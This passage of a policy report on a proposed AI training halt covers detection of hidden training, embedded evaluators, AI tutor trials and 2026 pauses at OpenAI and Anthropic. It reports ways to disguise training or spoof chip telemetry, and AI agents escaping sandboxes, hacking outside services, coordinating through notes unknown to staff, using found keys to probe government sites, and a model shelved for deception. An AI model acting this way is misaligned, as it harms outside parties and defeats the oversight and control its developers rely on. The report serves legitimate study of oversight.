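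At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. This figure is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could choose to respond only when many linked chips raised an alarm together, as they would in a large training run. A more serious weakness is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can cause the monitor to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would have to control the chips during the recording, and would probably have to repeat it whenever the company introduced a new service.

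One power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute checks, or about three a day. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. The strongest form of that disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long observations, but in small training experiments it needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. All of the power data were synthetic, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

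Sensors for single chips exist as working prototypes, but meters that recognise training in a whole building have worked only in simulation. The hardware tests focused on supervised training and fine-tuning. Accuracy may be lower for reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind much recent progress, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference. The draft permits small training runs, so an alarm would still need to be investigated.

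Inspectors could rely less on detection if the chips were physically unable to train a large model. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more data to flow between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest slow network cables, which would let a data centre run models for users but not carry out a large training run. The limit would have to apply mainly between servers, because both training and inference benefit from fast connections inside a server, as Scher and Thiergart note. Slow cables are unusually well suited to keeping existing AI in use, but they would prevent large training runs only until someone found a training method that needed less communication.

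### Chips that report on themselves

Scher and colleagues hope eventually to replace most on-site inspection with mechanisms inside the chips, which could report what a chip is doing or switch it off remotely. They expect developing versions that can withstand a hostile state to take two to five years. Retrofitting old chips would then take another year or two, if governments already knew where the chips were.

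The software side is further along. Nvidia chips already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used those readings to identify training on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest disguised cases. It caught at least 99.6% of the training that ran on several chips at once, which matters more for a treaty about large runs.

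Gargiulo and Kulp identify the main difficulty: the operator controls the software that collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. The results of Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari hold only if the hardware prevents this, and engineers still have to develop that protection. An outside probe avoids the problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

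### Checking methods and researchers

The draft's list of approved training methods is only a proposal. To enforce it, inspectors would have to check a developer's code before a medium-sized run began and then confirm that the developer ran that code.

Repeating parts of the work is one way to do this. In the protocol described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider divides training into blocks and records a fingerprint of each. A checker then repeats some blocks inside a protected part of a computer and compares the results, with a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. If a company had misreported 1% of the blocks, a random check of 300 would expose it with a probability of

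1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A run with 100,000 blocks would thus need only 0.3% of its work recalculated. The method covers only work that the company has declared, so inspectors would still need sensors to find undeclared training.

Research is much harder to monitor than training because it can be done without a large cluster. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could realistically stay in touch with a group that small, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in AI.

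The draft would also protect whistleblowers, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections could expose a project with hundreds of staff, since any one of them could report it. The interviews look less useful, because a researcher's own government may supervise them to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, and few people would reveal a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. This is the least tested part of their plan, although the plan relies on it to keep the FLOP limits effective for decades.

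### Evaluators inside the companies

People who work inside a company can learn about its methods and plans, which power meters don't record. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

They can also see problems that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

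In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

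Anthropic redacted heavily in the October assessment of its research pace, though METR was free to disclose this. The company said the information might help other developers advance faster. Redactions had been much less of a problem in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, except where marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. The pilot examined risks from AI agents inside the companies, whereas the October assessment examined how the companies make progress, their most valuable secret.

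Anthropic considers computing and training information too commercially sensitive to publish. A limit on training depends on that information, so outsiders would have to trust the evaluators.

OpenAI agreed to a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. They have more freedom to publish than METR (2026) had in June, when it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

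The evaluators embedded at OpenAI have narrow access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The team has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither assignment includes measuring how much computation OpenAI uses for training.

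Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the company had not kept the promise.

A more basic objection is that evaluators of this kind have no power. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks comparable ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

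The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. A law could give evaluators a permanent right of access and require someone other than the company to pay them. Ties between evaluators and companies are harder to avoid while so few people understand frontier training well enough to inspect it. For now, embedded evaluators can show whether a willing company is keeping its commitments, which makes them useful for pacing. They cannot find undisclosed data centres.

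### Privacy, trade secrets and state power

Most of the sensors would reveal little about ordinary users. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no prompts, training data or weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research that recovered details of a model's design, its weights and users' text from signals that chips give off. A probe meant to detect training could therefore also be used for spying.

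A probe that takes fewer measurements per second would probably leak less information, and it might still tell training from use. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the measurement rate by a factor of 256, their detector lost little accuracy. A treaty could therefore limit how often inspectors' probes take measurements.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would monitor the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and pass inspectors only hashes, short fingerprints that can confirm a copy of a message but do not contain its text. The device is meant to make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not directly prevent the work.

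Companies would have to disclose more than users would. The code and training data they submitted for approval might include trade secrets, medical records or banking details. Inspectors could not carry the data away, and the draft requires access controls and logs. But the technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received or produced, unfiltered. A Korean company that had found a better way to train small models would have good reason to fear that both governments, and perhaps American and Chinese companies, would learn the method.

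Researchers would bear the heaviest personal burden, because governments would track their jobs, question them and punish forbidden work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal limits, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. People who already expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive, but those who doubt it would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

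The draft gives more protection to governments' own secrets. It allows fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks at military and intelligence data centres. States would probably refuse to join otherwise, but a government that wanted to hide a training run would have a strong reason to put it in one of those data centres.

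## What trials and statistics show about AI already in schools and workplaces

A halt on training more capable models would leave schools and offices with the AI they have now, including its faults, and without anything that only a stronger model could do. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people gain from current models, whether they would gain more from better ones, and how many of the current models' abilities are still unused. The evidence is best in education, because researchers can give an AI tutor to randomly chosen classes and compare their results with those of other classes.

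### Three trials of AI tutors

Education researchers usually express a gain in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' scores are spread:

effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) / SD

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. An effect of 0.07 moves the same student to the 53rd, and an effect of −0.37 to the 36th.

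The best result of the three came from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students, aged 13 or older, in 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks, teachers of those classes built half of their lessons around Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks guiding questions. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the other classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be close to zero or almost double the estimate.

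Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year, which is partly why the comparison is impressive. Students who started ahead benefited more, with the effect rising by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation by which a student started above the average. Taken at face value, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one standard deviation below gained only 0.06 SD.

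Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, during the daily remedial sessions that struggling students already attended. Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, was one click away and would give hints but no answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which is about what other research has found for Khan Academy without the AI.

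Students rarely used the tutor for tutoring. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

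Grades fell in a trial of an AI assistant with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own assistant to their courses (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Recorded participation in quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

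These figures are hard to reconcile with how few students used the assistant. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that 15% of the students in the study used it. If 15% of those with access used it and it affected nobody else, users would have lost an average of 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD, which is not believable because it would drop a middling student below the first percentile. Perhaps professors taught differently once their course had an AI assistant, or the 15 professors who received it happened to grade more harshly that term. With so few professors, random assignment can easily leave the groups unequal. The university has held back the wider release.

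| Trial | Setting | Use of the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students, eight weeks, mathematics | 69% of students reached the intended 12 hours | +0.26 SD on tests |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 students, two years, remedial mathematics | The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year on tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, one semester, many subjects | 15% of students | −0.37 SD in grades within the same course |

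### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is how the tutor fitted into the lesson. In Sierra Leone, the teacher decided when students would use Gemini and for what, so using it was the day's lesson. Students in Tennessee had to notice their own confusion and ask for help, which many people of any age avoid. In Maryland, the assistant was another optional item on a course website. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

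Another school project offers weaker support for this explanation. Barshay reports that about half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a practice site with an AI tutor where teachers set the work. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they weren't randomly assigned, so they may just have been more motivated. Getting children to use a tutor also doesn't guarantee that they learn. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, found that in-person support made pupils use an AI literacy platform more, but Oreopoulos and Low note that achievement did not rise with use.

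The classes without AI differed too. Qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, so almost any well-organised lesson might have helped, and the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the pair work and the structured plan around it. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software in at least some of the comparison sessions, so that trial mostly compared one program with others. The Maryland study measured grades awarded by professors, and a student who skips quizzes may get a lower grade without having learned less.

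The kind of help students ask for probably matters too. About 74% of requests to the Maryland assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for comments on the student's own work. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

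A fourth trial suggests that Maryland's result may not be typical of universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design whatever use of AI they thought would suit their classes. Some built coaches that answer a question with another question, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the AI immediately and which would start a term later. Across 7,200 students in applied science and mathematics courses, the AI raised scores by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised paper exams. It had no detectable effect on how engaged or satisfied students were.

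Li and colleagues attribute the success to letting teachers design the tools, which were designed centrally in earlier studies. That is plausible but untested, because no class in their trial received a centrally designed tutor. Maryland's professors could also choose the materials their assistant drew on and whether it explained things directly or acted as a tutor. The two studies also differed in their exams. Li and colleagues excluded ten classes where students could have used AI during the exam, which was sensible, but they adopted this rule only after the trial had begun.

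Students can sometimes learn more with an ordinary chatbot, without added structure. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some undergraduates use one while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those students scored 0.27 SD higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, and the advantage lasted a week. Their later essays were hardly any better. A chatbot seems able to teach adults facts and concepts quickly when they are supervised and have nothing else to do, but most homework is not done under those conditions.

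### Whether a stronger model would teach better

None of the three trials shows that a stronger model would help. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro in the last weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, but every class switched at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of extra practice. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and a better one might have given better answers to the minority who asked it questions.

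*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. The researchers recruited 2,383 adults to study for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took a practice test, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took a second test without help. Those in the AI group were randomly assigned to one of 13 tutors, from small models with public weights to expensive commercial ones. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than a group that watched unrelated videos, which was similar to the gain with an expert human tutor.

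Northcutt and colleagues found no significant difference in learning among the 12 AI tutors tested on both halves of the exam (p = 0.755). The cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost 7 cents a session, and the most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost about $21.

This doesn't prove that all the tutors were equally good. Students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each tutor had about 160 students. The margin of error for a comparison between two tutors is therefore roughly

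1.96 × 16.4 × √(2/160) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The study could have missed a tutor that was more than 50% better than another. Experts who compared lesson plans and practice problems saw clear differences and tended to prefer those from Anthropic's Opus models, but the better plans did not lead to a measurable gain for students. Speed may have made up for some of the difference, since the slowest model took half a minute to reply and the fastest took two seconds, and students wrote more to the faster models.

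The study has other limits. The company Handshake AI funded it and paid the students, who took the second test right after the lesson. None of the students spent an hour studying practice problems alone, which might have worked just as well. Still, the study gives some support to Toh and Jain's idea that pupils could manage with a small model. They had cited no trial for that idea.

Google's main problem in Sierra Leone is achieving larger gains for students who start behind. Its researchers write that this will take deliberate work on teaching methods and lesson design, and will not follow automatically from greater accuracy or better explanations, even though Google would benefit if better models were enough. On present evidence, schools would therefore lose little from a halt. But that evidence mostly concerns mathematics and exam preparation, and a future tutor might do things that no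 current one can, such as reliably following a pupil's progress for years.

### How many people use AI at work, and what they get from it

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The Census figure may be lower than Gallup's 53% because it counts businesses, most of which are small, and because employees may use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

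In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before, even though models had improved greatly in the meantime. New software takes time to affect a firm's accounts, and the survey question doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones, but the figure suggests that better models alone are not enough to raise profits.

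The effects of AI are easier to see in programming, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise. This is a real gain, although developers under such an order also have a reason to split one change into two.

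AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so users may have wanted the extra releases less.

A simple formula, which engineers use for computers with one slow component, shows how a large gain can shrink in this way. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast, then

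overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

A 180% increase in activity corresponds to k = 2.8. With s = 0.36, the overall speed-up is 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it only to 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56. These numbers are illustrative, since 180% is the top of the range and activity is not quite the same as speed. But under these assumptions, faster coding alone would add little more, and a stronger model would bring large gains only if it also took over review, testing and decisions about what to build.

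### Slow absorption and the case for a freeze

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast AI changes society depends more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. Before a new tool changes how a hospital treats patients, the hospital has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better model doesn't make this work much quicker. The three expect capabilities to keep improving fast, and they call for institutional reform and a society better able to withstand harm from AI rather than a freeze.

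Someone who does favour a freeze can build on their premise. If organisations have used only a small part of what existing models can do, they will go on finding more uses for years after the last new model appears. The gains would come from new habits, better software around the models, and improvements to released models that cheaper computation and tools make possible. By Gallup's figures, the number of daily users would more than triple if everyone who now uses AI at work occasionally began to use it daily. The benefit would probably grow by less, since the people with the most to gain are likely to have started first.

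The argument is strongest for a halt of a few years, because the unused capability must run out at some point and nobody has measured how much there is.

Organisations may be slow to adopt AI partly because the models are not good enough. A lawyer who has to check every citation saves little time, and might adopt a model at once if it stopped inventing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much office work is open-ended. If current models cannot do it well, giving offices more time with the same models will help less than the optimists expect.

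The education trials support the view that existing AI is absorbed slowly more than they support this objection. Khanmigo could already coach a pupil through a fraction problem, but most pupils did not ask it to. For programming the evidence is mixed, since either new working practices or a model that reviews code reliably could ease the bottleneck in code review.

### What a halt would forgo

The case against a halt is strongest in science and medicine. OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so at least some discoveries seem to need more capable models than those already on sale. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases within 5 to 10 years also depends on further gains in capability.

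A halt in training can delay new drugs even when laboratories and regulators are slow. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to get from discovery to patients, and that only a stronger model can make the discovery. A five-year halt before the discovery then delays the drug by five years. If today's models can already suggest promising drugs faster than laboratories can test them, the same halt causes very little delay. Both situations probably exist for different diseases. In his forecast, Amodei does not identify which cures would have to wait.

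Some of the benefit comes from narrow models, which a halt could spare, and hurricane forecasting is the best example. America's National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. Coastal towns could use the extra day to evacuate. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that in the 2026 season up to early September, the model's forecasts of storms' paths beat the center's official ones by up to 30% five days ahead.

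Exemptions like those in the MIRI draft could cover weather models. But proving a theorem or planning an experiment from the research literature draws on general reasoning, and an exemption for general reasoning would allow the systems the halt is meant to prevent.

A halt would also reduce investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money leaves the country because companies spend it on imports. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, those percentages equal about $90 billion and $180 billion a year. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large", so today's economic benefit comes more from building data centres than from using AI.

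Some data centre construction would continue, since existing models would still need to run and wider use would require more capacity. A fall in share prices is a bigger worry, because investors have bought into companies they expect to sell far more capable AI, and a sudden ban on training would remove that prospect. A crash could cost more than the boom has added, especially if companies had borrowed against future revenue. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that this is a reason to announce it early and phase it in, and that a temporary loss of this size is small next to the risks they fear. A lasting halt would also forgo any growth that stronger models might have produced, which Furman's figures do not cover.

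### Harms from AI already in use

The harm that existing AI does would continue if it stayed in use. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen lawsuits alleging similar harms. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

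An AI product can evidently stay in use after its maker goes bankrupt and loses the public's trust. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented companions, went bankrupt two days before the states sued. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the service will keep running under its new owner. The sale includes adults' data but excludes data from accounts of users under 18. The states objected strongly to selling the conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

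Chatbots also mislead people in less dramatic ways. Before the November 2026 elections, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots how and where to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If errors were independent, someone who asked five such questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer (1 − 0.86⁵).

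Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot question.

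FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial that gave teachers, not pupils, an AI assistant. Pupils felt less motivated, and those whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower in their final exams. At universities, grades may be becoming a less reliable measure of learning. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) summarises research by Hausman and colleagues on about 36,000 students in Israel. After ChatGPT appeared, grades in courses that relied on take-home work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to other courses. The researchers think that students let AI do some of the work and learned no more than before.

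A limit on training addresses none of these problems, because the models already exist. The remedies are other laws, such as age checks, liability for harm, rules on companion chatbots, supervised exams, and a duty to send voters to the official source. A halt with no exemption for updates could make some of the problems worse. Polling places and deadlines change with every election, so a chatbot that can't be updated and doesn't look up current information will give more wrong answers each year.

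## What happened when companies paused training

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its strongest models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one. Both companies kept selling their existing models. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a practical test of keeping existing AI in use while restricting new training, though they were short and each company set its own terms.

### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

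OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The company was testing agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no access to outside systems. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

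OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several pauses. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards.

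Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack, gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from 2023, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first.

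The company spent much of the pause on isolation and monitoring. Before then, it had mostly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and it had not monitored some jobs in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

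The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, output would fall to 1 / 1.2 ≈ 83% of its previous level, which over a year equals losing two months of running time. The loss applies only to monitored work, and the company can buy more chips, but the loss continues for as long as the monitoring does.

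Forlini reports that work on customer products continued throughout. The one restriction on customers, in September, came from a shortage of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing ones could keep using Astra. Cheaper plans and the interface for software developers stayed open. A long halt in training might ease such shortages, since many of the same chips can serve users. OpenAI was already selling Astra no more than five weeks after announcing that it might have critical capabilities.

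OpenAI itself decided when to restart. METR investigated the attack independently but published its findings on 26 August, after the two-week pause had ended.

### The September halt

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model was working on a research question in a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working until an employee intervened two and a half hours later. The August rules gave staff half an hour to clear an alarm or pause the job, so OpenAI had evidently improved its detection of escapes more than its ability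 to stop them.

OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training its latest models, hours after it disclosed other incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that used developer keys they had found to reach government data, and others that reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agents obtained only public information, but nobody had asked them to do either.

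TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused evaluations and the running of its most capable models with tools, as well as training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, says reinforcement learning and "internal inference" resumed on 1 October. The restriction on use therefore seems to have applied to OpenAI's own staff, and neither report mentions a customer losing access to a model.

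OpenAI's September halt applied only to activity inside the company. This makes technical sense because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, and an agent with internet access can break into a website whether or not anyone is updating its weights. A law that copied the halt would restrict both the training and the use of unreleased models, but leave released models unrestricted. Restricting only training would have let OpenAI's staff keep running the same models with tools.

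The halt ended six days after it was announced. OpenAI blocked frontier models from accessing the internet during training and began searching for weaknesses in its research systems. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment work. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If they already existed on 1 October, OpenAI resumed training without knowing about them.

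Days into the halt, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Holding back a finished model protects the public from it, but staff can still use it to build the next one unless the company restricts that too. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November.

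### Anthropic's delay

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Its revised policy, as quoted by Axios, gave the reason that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In mid-August the company still said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

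By November, Anthropic had changed its mind and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

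He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay in pretraining makes the finished model six weeks late, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

A forum commenter, Archimedes, suggested that the delay might have barely set Anthropic back, because the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that such a public false claim would probably produce a whistleblower. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought Amodei would not sacrifice the company's reputation for so small a gain. Those replies are reasons to believe that the delay happened, but they don't address how much it set Anthropic back. Someone with access to the company's earlier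 training schedule and its records of chip use could determine that.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That step may set the company back more, since those researchers can't work on improving the next model's abilities in the meantime.

Amodei announced a delay in pretraining only. Kaplan objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and this objection applies to Anthropic's own delay if the company used the idle chips for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August pause stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models, but the company announced no halt to pretraining.

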